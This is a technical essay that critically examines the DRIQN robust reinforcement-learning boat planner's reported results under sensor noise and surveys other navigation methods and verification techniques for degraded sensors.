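According to the paper's abstract, DRIQN achieves "+13.51% success rate, -12.28% collision rate" compared with the runner-up. Both figures are relative changes at noise level 0.6. DRIQN's success rate was 42% and the runner-up's was 37%, a difference of 5 percentage points, or 13.51% of 37%.

The collision figure compares DRIQN and IQN under different strategies. Adaptive DRIQN collided in 50% of runs, and greedy IQN in 57%. But adaptive DRIQN reached the goal in only 30% of runs, fewer than greedy IQN, and timed out in about 20%. Neither DRIQN strategy therefore achieves both headline improvements. Greedy DRIQN has the higher success rate, but it reduces collisions from 57% to 55%, a relative reduction of 3.5%. Some operators might still prefer adaptive DRIQN, because a timeout may be much better than a collision for a boat that can wait for help.

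At noise level 0.2, the Bug algorithm collided in 33% of runs, a lower rate than any version of DRIQN, although it also timed out in 41%. The paper's conclusion that DRIQN is better on all six metrics is therefore too strong.

### Time and energy

The abstract also reports savings of 35.46% in time and 27.99% in energy. At noise level 0.6, greedy DRIQN averaged 93.5 seconds and greedy IQN averaged 144.9. Zhang and colleagues state that these averages include only successful runs. Such averages can mislead because each method succeeds on a different set of runs, so a planner that reaches only nearby goals would look fast.

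The average times may include runs that timed out. Across the 21 combinations of method and noise level in the table above, average time and timeout rate have a correlation of 0.98, and each extra percentage point of timeouts goes with about 11 more seconds. In the original simulator, a training run stops after 1,000 steps of one second each. If a timed-out run lasts about 1,000 seconds, one more timeout per hundred runs would add about 10 seconds to an average over all runs, close to the 11 seconds observed.

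If the averages include timeouts, IQN's higher timeout rate at level 0.6 (6% of runs, against 2% for DRIQN) would account for about 40 of the 51 seconds DRIQN saved. Timeouts do not explain the result at level 0.4, where both methods timed out in 4% of runs and DRIQN was still 34 seconds faster. DRIQN probably finds quicker routes, but the 35% figure may overstate the difference.

### Greedy and adaptive strategies

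Adaptive caution helps a little when the sensors are accurate. On maps with four whirlpools and six obstacles, Lin and colleagues found that the adaptive rule succeeded 95% of the time and the greedy one 94%. With noisy sensors, the adaptive rule lowered success in all six comparisons. Success fell by 6 percentage points for IQN at noise level 0.6, 14 at 0.4 and 15 at 0.2. For DRIQN, it fell by 12, 16 and 30 points at the same levels. The rule reduced collisions only for DRIQN at level 0.6.

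Zhang and colleagues blame the noise, which they argue distorts the predicted return distributions the rule depends on. Noise can also distort the distance to the nearest obstacle if the boat measures it with LiDAR. Suppose 20 beams all hit obstacles 8 metres away, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1 metre. The shortest of the 20 readings then averages about 6.1 metres, so the rule sets $\alpha$ to 0.61 instead of 0.8 and makes the boat more cautious than the true distance warrants.

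Under both explanations, the adaptive rule should do less harm as the noise falls, but it did more harm. This may be partly because the greedy agents had more successes to lose at low noise. 1.5 million steps may also have been too few to learn the lower quantiles, which depend on rare bad outcomes. The mean can be roughly right while those quantiles are still wrong, and the adaptive rule gives them extra weight near obstacles. Testing the adaptive rule on the same networks without noise would help separate these explanations.

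### Replacing all the gradients

DRIQN replaces gradients only in the last layer. To test this choice, Zhang and colleagues trained a variant, DRIQN-W, that replaces them in all four layers. At noise level 0.6 with the greedy strategy, DRIQN-W succeeded in 22% of runs, compared with 42% for DRIQN and 37% for ordinary IQN. DRIQN-W's average time was 358 seconds.

DRIQN-W collided in 54% of runs, about as often as DRIQN. Another 24% presumably timed out, so the variant mostly turned successes into timeouts rather than collisions. This result fits Zhang and colleagues' argument for changing only the last layer, but it also raises doubts about the worst-group update itself, because using it throughout the network was worse than not using it at all.

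The comparison does not show how much of DRIQN's lead comes from the group weights. DRIQN also trains its earlier layers with scaled-down gradients and a decaying learning rate, a schedule that the main text describes only for DRIQN. If ordinary IQN trained at a constant rate, as it did in the original planner, the smaller steps could have made DRIQN's training more stable regardless of its group weights. Testing an IQN agent with the same schedule and equal group weights would show how much the group weights contribute.

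### How certain is the lead over IQN?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns that results from a few training runs can mislead without intervals to show their uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues shade the spread between seeds on their learning curves but give no intervals for the rates in their tables. They also do not state how many episodes each rate rests on. One evaluation of nine networks on 15 maps would give 135 episodes. If these were independent, the standard error of the difference between success rates of 42% and 37% would be

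$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58 + 0.37 \times 0.63}{135}} \approx 0.059,$$

or about 6 percentage points. The 95% interval for DRIQN's lead would run from −7 to +17 points.

DRIQN beat greedy IQN in all four comparisons, by 5, 5, 2 and 4 points. If the comparisons were independent, the average lead of 4 points would have a standard error of 3, so chance could explain it. The 20-point drop from DRIQN to DRIQN-W is much clearer, with a standard error of about 5.5 under the same assumptions.

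Detecting a small difference takes many trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. For 42% and 37%, the same kind of calculation gives about 1,500 episodes per method.

#### Shared test maps

Testing both methods on the same maps can reduce the number of episodes needed to compare them. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) models a robot's score on a test as the sum of its average ability, a term for the test's difficulty, and remaining noise. When two robots take the same test, the difficulty term cancels out of the difference between their scores.

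For results that are simply success or failure, the precision depends on how often the two methods disagree, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) explains. If they disagree on a fraction $d$ of 135 matched episodes, the standard error of a 5-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - 0.05^2}{135}}.$$

At these success rates, the two agents' outcomes would differ in 48% of episodes if they were independent, which gives the earlier standard error of 6 points. If the outcomes differed in 25% of episodes, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and about 780 matched episodes would be enough for a reliable test. The existing 5-point lead would be significant with 135 episodes only if the outcomes differed in no more than about 9% of them.

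Networks trained from different random weights seem unlikely to disagree so rarely. The start and goal also changed at each evaluation, so the two methods may have attempted different routes on the same map, in which case only part of the difficulty would cancel when they are compared.

Reusing the same maps also has a drawback, because nine networks tested on one map do not provide nine independent pieces of evidence about how a method would do on other maps. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in robot tests. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole scenes, keeping all the repeated runs of each scene together.

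#### Differences between trained networks

More episodes reduce the luck involved in each run, but they do not remove the luck involved in training. Let $K$ be the number of networks per method, $m$ the number of episodes per network, $p_i$ the average success rate of method $i$, and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the true success rate between its networks. With a fresh map for each episode, the difference between two methods has a squared standard error of

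$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{2} \left[ \sigma_i^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i) - \sigma_i^2}{m} \right].$$

The next table applies this to the 42% and 37% success rates, with nine networks and the same spread for each method. All figures are in percentage points.

| Standard deviation between networks | Standard error, 15 episodes each | Standard error, 500 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
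| 20 | 10.9 | 9.5 |

A later experiment in the same simulator suggests that success rates can vary widely between networks trained with the same method. In *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five networks per method for 3 million steps and tested each on 500 maps with eight whirlpools and ten obstacles. They describe no sensor noise. Ordinary IQN succeeded in 64.8% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 22.7 percentage points between networks.

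One failed training run seems to account for most of that spread. IQN's timeout rate had a mean of 13.3% and a standard deviation of 29.5 points, which is consistent with one network timing out in about 66% of its runs and the other four almost never doing so. If so, those four succeeded in 72% to 75% of runs on average, close to the 76% that Lin and colleagues measured for greedy IQN on maps with the same numbers of whirlpools and obstacles. In the DRIQN experiments, one IQN network scoring 45 points below the other eight would lower the nine-network average by 5 points, which equals DRIQN's lead at level 0.6.

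The 2026 study introduces RQIQN, another robust form of IQN. Its ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around the TD targets of a single transition, so it guards against errors in estimating quantiles from a few targets, not against a change in the weather. It shifts each target by an amount that depends on the quantile level $\tau$. In one version, the shift is $\epsilon(2\tau - 1)$, where $\epsilon$ is the radius of the ball. With $\epsilon = 1$, the target for the 10% quantile moves down by 0.8 and the target for the 90% quantile moves up by 0.8. The mean stays the same, and the wider gaps counteract the tendency of learned quantiles to shrink towards it. The boat experiments used a different formula with the same general effect, and the radius decreased during training.

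RQIQN succeeded in 83.2% of runs, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points across networks. It beat even the four IQN networks that appear to have trained normally. The adaptive rule raised RQIQN's success rate to 85.6% and IQN's from 64.8% to 71.0%, whereas it had lowered success rates under sensor noise. Zhang and colleagues compared RQIQN with IQN and DQN but not with DRIQN, the other robust method.

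### Evidence missing for a worst-case claim

DRIQN trains for the worst noise group, but its published success rates pool all the groups in a test. Its 42% success rate at level 0.6 could be 42% under both Gaussian and Poisson noise, or 60% under one and 24% under the other. In the second case, if IQN's 37% were even across the groups, DRIQN would do worse than IQN in the worst condition despite its better average. Separate success and collision rates for each noise type would show whether this happens. They would be most useful in the test with four types, because a partial sensor failure may be much more dangerous than mild Gaussian noise.

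The experiments also never test DRIQN on a type of noise that was absent from its training. Zhang and colleagues could, for example, train on Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise and then test on occlusion. Group DRO gives no guarantee outside mixtures of its training groups, so only such a test could show whether DRIQN has learned something more general about unreliable sensors.

The evaluation also lacks two important baselines. IQN with balanced batches would show how much equal sampling contributes, and standard group DRO would show whether the quadratic program is better than a method that needs less computation.

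An agent with memory might be the most demanding comparison. If the noise level is proportional to the variance, and errors in successive scans are independent and average zero, averaging three scans would reduce the noise level from 0.6 to 0.2. Greedy IQN succeeded in 37% of runs at 0.6 and 61% at 0.2, a gap almost five times as large as DRIQN's lead. The gain from averaging would be smaller in practice, because the boat moves between scans and would have to correct for its own motion, and averaging would not remove a steady bias. Still, a simple filter could plausibly help more than robust training does, and the two could work together.

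All these results come from simulation, and Zhang and colleagues list real-world tests as future work. A real boat would also encounter biased sensor readings and noise that changes during a trip.

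## Other navigation systems tested with degraded sensors

Worst-group training changes how an agent learns from bad sensor readings, but it doesn't improve the readings. A second sensor or a memory of earlier readings can give the agent better information, and a separate controller can block dangerous commands. Some systems that use these defences have run on real robots.

The fog example shows how much extra readings can be worth. In fog the sensor errs 30% of the time, and going ahead after one "clear" reading is worth −8. Suppose a second sensor errs only 10% of the time in fog, independently of the first. After a "clear" reading from both, the chance that the obstacle is near is

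$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.045,$$

and going ahead is worth about +7.3. Memory helps too. Two independent "clear" readings from the foggy sensor alone raise the value to 0.7, and three raise it to 5.6. If the sensor repeats the same error every time, though, the extra readings add nothing and the value stays at −8.

### Inferring depth from a grayscale image

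Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements*, built a quadrotor with a three-part system that uses a grayscale image to fill gaps in its depth image, which records a distance for each pixel.

1. An encoder compresses the two images into 64 numbers, written $z$.
2. A decoder $D$ reconstructs the depth image from $z$. In half the training examples, blank squares cover 20–50% of the depth image that enters the encoder, but the target is the undamaged image $I_d$. The encoder therefore has to learn what the grayscale image reveals about the missing distances.
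3. A policy receives $z$ along with the drone's motion, its last action, and the direction and distance of the goal. A recurrent layer carries a summary of earlier steps forward.

The encoder and decoder minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(z) - I_d\|^2 + \lambda\, \text{MMD}\big(p(z),\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where the second term keeps the distribution of the codes close to a standard Gaussian. The design is called a Wasserstein autoencoder, but it has no ambiguity set and is not a form of DRO. On unseen images, the mean squared error of the reconstruction rose from 0.0060 with complete depth images to 0.0080 with half of each image blank.

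PPO then trained the policy in simulated rooms. In some rooms, half of the depth image was blank, but the grayscale image was always intact. The policy was compared only with DCE-RL, which uses depth alone and was trained without blank patches. The table gives success rates.

| Obstacles | DCE-RL, full depth | Cross-modal, full depth | DCE-RL, half blank | Cross-modal, half blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
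| 0 | 99.95% | 91.1% | 0.3% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 0.1% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 78.1% | 0.04% | 68.1% |
| 20 | 74.8% | 66.9% | 0% | 32.8% |

With full depth images, the cross-modal policy did 8 to 14 percentage points worse than DCE-RL. Sawant and colleagues attribute this to fitting two images into the 64 numbers that DCE-RL uses for one. With half the image blank, DCE-RL failed even in rooms without obstacles, mostly by running out of time, so hidden obstacles cannot be the main cause of its failures. It had never learned to fly with blank patches. The study did not test a depth-only policy trained with such patches, which would have shown how much the grayscale image contributes. With 20 obstacles and half the depth image blank, the cross-modal policy still crashed in 61% of runs.

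For the real flights, Sawant and colleagues switched off the depth camera's infrared projector, which helps the camera measure plain or poorly lit surfaces. On average, 25–30% of the depth pixels were degraded, with a peak of 61%. The drone flew along a corridor 28 metres long and 4 metres wide, past five or six upright panels, to a goal 24 metres ahead. It reached the goal in all seven reported flights, each with a different arrangement of panels, in 19 to 23 seconds. Sawant and colleagues do not say whether they attempted other flights, and they did not fly DCE-RL for comparison.

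Seven successes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the true success rate were 78%, as in simulation with five obstacles and half the depth image blank, seven successes in a row would occur about 18% of the time. But the flights show that the policy can work outside the simulator with real gaps in its depth data.

Fog would be a harder test because it would create false echoes that look like valid distances, which are harder for software to recognise than missing pixels. It would also blur the grayscale image, so both sources of information would degrade together.

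### Losing a whole sensor

*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, 2026) tested a simulated ground robot that lost its cameras, its LiDAR or both. The robot's recurrent network copies the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and it learned by imitating a conventional planner, not by reinforcement learning. Each run took place in a 14-metre square arena with 20 obstacles. The next table compares this network with a similar one that never had LiDAR, using the same 500 layouts in every cell.

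| Network | Success with cameras | Success without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with LiDAR, LiDAR on | 96.6% | 64.6% |
| Trained with LiDAR, LiDAR off | 83.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained without LiDAR | 95.2% | 53.4% |

LiDAR recovered some of the performance lost when the cameras were unavailable. But when the LiDAR failed, the network trained with it did worse than the network trained without it, whether or not the cameras were available, so a policy can come to depend on an extra sensor. This comparison rests on one training run per network, and the two runs differed in length.

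Sensor dropout, which disables sensors at random during training, is meant to prevent such dependence. Two of the other networks in the study, both built on standard image-recognition models, were trained with camera and LiDAR dropout. With LiDAR but no cameras, they succeeded in 44.6% and 56.6% of runs, while the fly network, trained without dropout, succeeded in 64.6%. The networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether dropout helps.

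The success rates also overstate safety, because a collision did not count as a failure. With LiDAR but no cameras, the fly network averaged 40 collisions per run. The simulated LiDAR had no noise, so the study measures the effect of losing a sensor, not of a sensor becoming less accurate.

When both cameras cut out for half of every four-second cycle, the fly network still succeeded in 89.6% of runs. It may have used its memory to steer during the gaps, or it may have done most of its steering while the cameras worked. Neither this study nor the one by Sawant and colleagues measures how much memory contributes, because the first tested only recurrent networks and the second did not test its policy without the recurrent layer.

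### A learned policy with a conventional planner

Hybrid planners let a learned policy adjust a conventional planner instead of steering directly. Castellani, Turco and Prattichizzo (2026), in *3D RL-DWA*, combine reinforcement learning with the dynamic window approach, which considers only the velocities a robot can reach within one time step. The planner gives each candidate velocity $v$ a score

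$$G(v) = \alpha\,\text{vel}(v) + \beta\,\text{dir}(v) + \gamma\,\text{clear}(v) + \zeta\,\text{head}(v)$$

for speed, smoothness of direction, clearance from obstacles and heading towards the goal, and picks the velocity with the highest score. At every step, the learned policy sets the four weights.

Castellani and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microrobot that changes shape as it moves through blood vessels. They added Gaussian noise to its range readings, with a standard deviation of about 5%, 10% or 20% of the average measured distance. The table shows the mean share of the route the robot completed.

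| Range readings per step | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 72.1% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| 25 | 78.4% | 76.2% | 66.8% |
| 50 | 91.6% | 84.3% | 75.8% |

The robot got slightly further on average with 50 high-noise readings than with 15 low-noise readings, so denser sensing made up for the much lower accuracy. The errors were independent and averaged zero, which makes them the easiest kind to correct with extra readings.

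Without added noise, the hybrid completed much more of the route than a policy that set the velocities directly. Castellani and colleagues did not test that policy under noise, so the experiment does not show that the planner makes the robot more tolerant of sensor noise. The planner computes clearance from the same noisy readings, so a false range can cause errors in both the planner and the policy.

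### Training with corrupted readings

Lin and colleagues' 2024 boat navigation agent, AC-IQN, combines IQN with a second network that outputs continuous changes in thrust. They trained it with perception errors, using a simplified simulator that added random errors to the position, speed and size of every nearby object. They tested it in Gazebo, a more realistic simulator, with wind, waves and slight LiDAR noise. In these tests, the boats also had to detect objects from LiDAR points, which caused further errors.

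Lin and colleagues ran 100 episodes in each of six settings, from three boats in open water to five boats among four buoys. An episode failed if any boat collided or took more than 90 seconds. AC-IQN generally had the highest success rate of the eight methods. SAC came closest on safety but took over 40% longer on average. All the learning agents trained with the perception errors, so the tests do not measure how much that training helped. All the tests used the same level of LiDAR noise.

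*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of corrupted images and depth more directly. The benchmark tests seven models for indoor robots that follow spoken-style instructions or search for an object, using eight kinds of image corruption, such as blur and darkness, and four kinds of depth corruption. Gaussian depth noise reduced VLFM's success rate from 50% to 0% and L3MVN's from 50% to 2%, but WMNav's only from 55% to 49%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WMNav copes better because it makes most of its decisions from colour images and uses depth only to locate things in space.

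VLFM was also the most robust of the seven to image corruption, keeping 94% of its usual success rate on average. A policy that tolerates nearly every fault in one sensor can therefore still fail completely when another becomes noisy.

Jiang and colleagues then retrained one model, ETPNav, on corrupted data in several ways. In one version they drew a new corruption for every frame, and in another they used the same corruption throughout an episode. The model trained with per-episode corruption kept a larger share of its normal success rate, 92% against 89% for image faults and 72% against 67% for depth faults. DRIQN's noise groups are also based on faults that last for the whole episode.

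A third version resembles worst-group training. It also keeps one corruption per episode, but samples a corruption more often if the model did badly on it in an earlier evaluation. The table compares this version with even sampling.

| Success rate of ETPNav | Even sampling | More weight on weak corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst image corruption | 52% | 58% |
| Gaussian depth noise | 59% | 38% |
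| Missing depth data (worst depth corruption) | 25% | 32% |
| Depth echoes from reflections | 43% | 56% |
| Coarsely rounded depth | 61% | 63% |

Extra weight improved the worst result for both sensors, but success under Gaussian depth noise fell by 21 percentage points, a trade-off typical of worst-case training. Unlike DRIQN, the method sets its weights from success rates rather than prediction losses, so a condition does not get extra weight just because its outcomes are hard to predict.

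Depth faults had a better remedy than putting more weight on weak conditions. A student network trained to imitate a model already trained on corrupted data succeeded in at least 42% of runs under every depth corruption. Small correction layers in the depth encoder raised that minimum to 54%, although the equivalent layers for images worked badly.

In a small trial on a real robot, ETPNav reached its goal in 25 steps with clean images and 50 with dark, noisy ones. After training on corrupted data, it needed 42 steps with the dark, noisy ones. Jiang and colleagues report a single step count for each condition, so the trial shows that the method can work on a robot but not how reliably it works.

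### Distributional robustness in the controller

DRO can also act while the robot drives. Long, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, use it to limit a wheeled robot's commands. Their starting point is a control barrier function, a quantity that stays positive as long as the robot is safe. Here it is the distance $h$ between the robot's body and the nearest obstacle, and every command must satisfy

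$$\dot h + \alpha_h h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes. With the $\alpha_h$ of 1.5 that Long and colleagues use, a robot 0.4 metres from a wall may approach it at no more than 0.6 metres per second. The limit falls as the robot gets closer, so with exact measurements it never hits the wall.

Noise makes both $h$ and $\dot h$ uncertain. Let $C(u,\xi)$ be the left side of the condition for a command $u$ and one possible set of sensor-based values $\xi$. The controller takes $N$ samples of $\xi$ from LiDAR points and estimates of the robot's position, then places a Wasserstein ball $\mathcal{M}$ of radius $r$ around them. The command must satisfy

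$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{M}} P\big(C(u,\xi) \ge 0\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

which means that the safety condition holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ under every distribution in the ball. Among the commands that pass, the controller looks for one that follows the planned path and stays close to a preferred speed.

Long and colleagues replace this constraint with a stricter one, based on CVaR, that a computer can solve in about 7 milliseconds. They use five samples and $\epsilon = 0.1$. With those settings, the stricter constraint simplifies to

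$$\min_i C(u,\xi_i) \;\ge\; 10\, r\, \max(1, |v|, |\omega|),$$

where $v$ is the forward speed and $\omega$ the turning rate. The most dangerous of the five samples must pass with a margin to spare. If $r$ is 0.01, the robot 0.4 metres from the wall may approach at 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.6.

If the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\bar\epsilon$, the safety condition holds with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)(1-\bar\epsilon)$, which is 85.5% for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.05$. This guarantee applies to a single moment, not a whole trip. It also requires samples from the true distribution, but the controller deliberately selects the five most dangerous LiDAR points. That selection makes the controller more cautious, but the proof does not cover it.

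Long and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials per method at each noise level. The ordinary barrier method in the table relies on the nearest LiDAR point, and the map-based method builds a statistical map of distances. Each cell gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision and the percentage that ended with the robot stuck.

| LiDAR noise, position noise (standard deviations) | Distributionally robust | Ordinary barrier | Map-based barrier |
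|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.01 | 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 |
| 0.05, 0.05 | 0.7 / 1.8 | 25.8 / 3.3 | 13.9 / 31.3 |
| 0.1, 0.05 | 1.8 / 6.6 | 58.3 / 8.9 | 22.0 / 65.4 |

The three methods hardly differ at the lowest noise level, but in the two noisier settings the gaps in collision rate are far too large to be due to chance. However, the simplified constraint suggests a missing baseline, an ordinary barrier with a fixed extra margin. It might also avoid many of the collisions, and testing it would show how much the Wasserstein ball adds.

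Long and colleagues also ran 150 trials with a real robot, 50 for each of three body shapes, among randomly placed obstacles and three people walking. The robot never collided, but it got stuck in 13 trials, all with the two larger bodies, including 8 of the 50 with the widest. If the trials were independent, the true collision rate in these conditions is probably below 2%. The LiDAR had only its normal indoor noise, and no other controller was tested in the same trials.

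The method assumes that errors are bounded and independent from beam to beam, but fog can shorten many readings at once or hide an obstacle entirely. Five samples from such a scan would all be wrong in the same way. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports a consistent error in a four-legged robot, whose motion estimate fell short of the true distance travelled by up to 18%. In several of ten trials, an ordinary barrier controller relied on the estimate and did not correct the robot's course enough.

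### Comparisons with distributionally robust learning

None of these studies compared its system with DRIQN or another agent that learns by DRO. The closest to a direct comparison is Jiang and colleagues' test of even and weighted sampling on the same model. The systems also can't be ranked by success rate, because a drone in a corridor, a microrobot in a blood vessel and a boat among whirlpools face different obstacles, and each study defines success differently.

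| What the method adds | Example | When it stops helping | Rivals in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Grayscale images (Sawant and colleagues) | Both sensors degrade together | One depth-only policy |
| Memory | Recurrent layers in the drone and fly networks | The same error persists | No version without memory |
| A cautious training objective | DRIQN | The condition has no noise group | DQN, IQN and two classical planners |
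| A hard constraint | Robust barrier (Long and colleagues) | Errors are biased or obstacles go undetected | Two other barrier controllers |

A single robot could use all four methods. DRIQN's group weights affect only the training loss, so its network could take in a second sensor or include a recurrent layer. The boat could then check each action against a barrier constraint before carrying it out.

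The last step would need more work on a boat than on Long and colleagues' robot. Their method needs a model of how the vehicle moves, or samples of possible models, and DRIQN's boat has no map of the currents. They also assume that a command immediately changes the robot's speed towards an obstacle. A boat responds to its engines gradually, so it may be unable to stop in time once the distance condition fails. Long and colleagues leave the barrier functions that handle such delays to future work.

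## Checking the worst case before deployment

Even if a boat combines robust training with extra sensors and a safety constraint in its controller, its operator still needs to know how often it will collide. Training does not establish this rate, because DRIQN reduces the largest prediction loss among its recorded noise groups, while a safety claim is about collisions and must cover weather and faults that the replay buffer may not contain. Zhang and colleagues measured collision rates only under kinds of noise the agents had trained on, and DRIQN's lead over IQN could be due to chance.

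### How much sensor error a policy tolerates

Robust training uses a set of noise models to find a policy. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead take a finished policy and ask how far the sensor can depart from its specification before the policy's value falls below the minimum its operator will accept. They call this the Policy Observation Robustness Problem.

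Let $Z_0(o \mid a, s')$ be the specified probability of reading $o$ when action $a$ leads to state $s'$. A deviation of $\delta$ allows any observation model $Z'$ that changes each of these probabilities by at most $\delta$. If $V_Z$ is the policy's expected return under model $Z$, and $\Delta$ is the largest acceptable loss, the problem is

$$\max \; \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{Z_0} - V_{Z'} \le \Delta \;\text{ for every } Z' \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } Z_0.$$

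Suppose the boat in the fog example goes ahead after every "clear" reading and waits after every "obstacle" reading. With a sensor error rate of $e$, each encounter is worth $5 - 30e$ on average, or +2 at the clear-weather rate of 0.1. A deviation of $\delta$ lets the error rate rise to $0.1 + \delta$, so the worst average value is $2 - 30\delta$. An operator who requires a value of at least zero can accept a deviation of up to 1/15, or one error in six readings. Fog, with an error rate of 30%, is well beyond that limit.

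Readings that are impossible under $Z_0$ stay impossible under every $Z'$. If the specification rules out a "clear" reading near an obstacle, even $\delta = 1$ does not allow one. The designer therefore has to give every conceivable false reading nonzero probability in $Z_0$.

The method limits the loss of return, but a designer can make it limit collisions instead by ending the trip with a reward of −1 after a collision and setting every other reward to zero. The undiscounted value is then minus the probability of a collision.

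### Finding the worst observation model

Kraske and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm called Robust Interval Search. It requires the policy to be a finite-state controller, which has a fixed list of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action, and the next reading determines the next node. For a given $\delta$, the algorithm finds the policy's worst value as follows.

1. Pair every state of the world with every memory node. A pair determines the next action, so the pairs form a Markov chain.
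2. Split each time step in two. The vehicle moves in the first half, and the sensor reading selects the next node in the second.
3. Replace each reading probability $p$ with the interval from $p - \delta$ to $p + \delta$, cut off at 0 and 1.
4. Update the value of every pair repeatedly, each time giving as much probability as the intervals allow to the readings that lead to the lowest values.

Splitting the time step keeps the reading probabilities separate from the motion probabilities. Without the split, the worst case could include reading probabilities that do not add up to 1.

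An outer loop then searches for the largest acceptable $\delta$. Increasing $\delta$ keeps all the previous observation models and adds new ones, so the worst value cannot rise, which makes bisection possible. In the fog example, bisection tests 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which all give negative values, and then 0.0625, which gives +0.125. The largest acceptable $\delta$ must therefore lie between 0.0625 and 0.125. Twenty-four halvings narrow the range to less than $10^{-7}$, the tolerance that Kraske and colleagues use.

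Policies differ widely in how much deviation they tolerate. In Tiger, a standard test problem in which an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger, a deviation of 0.015 reduces the policy's value by 25%. In RockSample, where a rover decides which rocks to visit, the same loss requires a deviation of 0.71 on a 5 × 5 grid, and the loss never exceeds 35%, however large the deviation.

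The four steps let nature use a different observation model at each memory node, which Bovy and colleagues call zero stickiness. Kraske and colleagues prove that nature gains nothing more by using the full history. The running time is polynomial in the number of pairs. If nature must keep one model throughout, as with a permanently miscalibrated sensor, its choices at different nodes are linked. The problem then has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, and the known upper bound on the running time is exponential in the number of uncertain probabilities.

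| Problem | States | Time if nature keeps one model | Time if nature may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 801 | 2 minutes | 1.7 seconds |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid | 6,273 | 3.5 hours | 6 minutes |
| RockSample, 8 × 8 grid | 16,385 | Not reported | 31 minutes |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | 4.6 minutes | 0.006 seconds |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | Ran out of memory | 0.013 seconds |

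The RockSample times are only roughly comparable because the one-model runs covered 35 steps and the others had no time limit. For the same task and horizon, the faster version never gives a larger $\delta$ than the slower one, so an operator can use its $\delta$ as a cautious answer even when the noise is steady.

### A rover on uncertain sand

Kraske and colleagues apply the method to a rover that can take a sandy corridor or a longer route. The rover can cross sand with large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but it gets stuck in sand with large, angular grains or small, smooth ones. It measures grain size and texture, and each measurement is right 99% of the time.

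In a simplified version, all four kinds of sand are equally likely. Crossing earns a reward of 1, the detour earns 0.9, and getting stuck earns 0. If the rover picks the wrong route with probability $x$, its expected reward is $0.95 - 0.5x$. It picks the wrong route when exactly one of its two measurements is wrong. Each is wrong with probability 0.01, so $x = 2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0198$ and the expected reward is 0.940.

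With $\delta = 0.1$, each measurement can be wrong 11% of the time. If nature keeps one model, $x$ rises to $2 \times 0.89 \times 0.11 = 0.196$ and the value falls to 0.852. If nature can change the model, the worst case after a wrong size reading is a texture reading that is correct 99% of the time, the most that the settings allow, because a second error would cancel the first. Then $x = 0.89 \times 0.11 + 0.11 \times 0.99 = 0.207$, and the value is 0.847. For an acceptable loss of 10%, the largest deviation is 0.1078 if the model is fixed and 0.1006 if it can change.

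In the full version, the rover also drives across a grid. With an acceptable loss of 20% over 50 steps and a model that nature may change, the search returns $\delta = 0.2$, so the accuracy of each measurement can fall from 99% to 79%. In simulations under the worst model, the rover takes the detour more often when the sand is passable but still arrives, while on impassable sand it drives in more often and gets stuck. A 20% loss of value can therefore come almost entirely from lost rovers, and an operator who cares mainly about those should penalize them directly in the reward.

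The same calculation can compare policies. In a factory example, two inspection policies both initially accept about one in 100 faulty parts. One relies on a machine that is 99% accurate, and the other is designed for one that is about 90% accurate. The second tolerates much more measurement error. DRIQN and ordinary IQN could differ in the same way even if their average success rates were equal.

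### From finite controllers to a neural policy

A boat like DRIQN's has a continuous position, heading and speed. Dividing a 50-by-50-metre map into half-metre squares and allowing 36 headings and ten speeds gives 3.6 million states, over 200 times as many as the largest problem in the table. The result would also apply only to that map.

LiDAR readings are a bigger obstacle because even a coarse scan of 20 beams with ten distance levels each has $10^{20}$ possible values, and the observation model needs a probability for each value in every state. The deviation $\delta$ also stops being informative, because when thousands of readings are possible, changing each probability by 0.001 can replace the whole distribution.

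DRIQN's lack of memory would make this check easier. Its network turns each scan into one of nine actions, so a controller with nine nodes could represent it, and a designer could group all the scans that lead to the same action. The designer would still have to estimate how often the network picks each action in each state, and errors in those estimates would weaken the guarantee. A recurrent network would be harder to check because its memory is a list of continuous numbers rather than a finite set of nodes.

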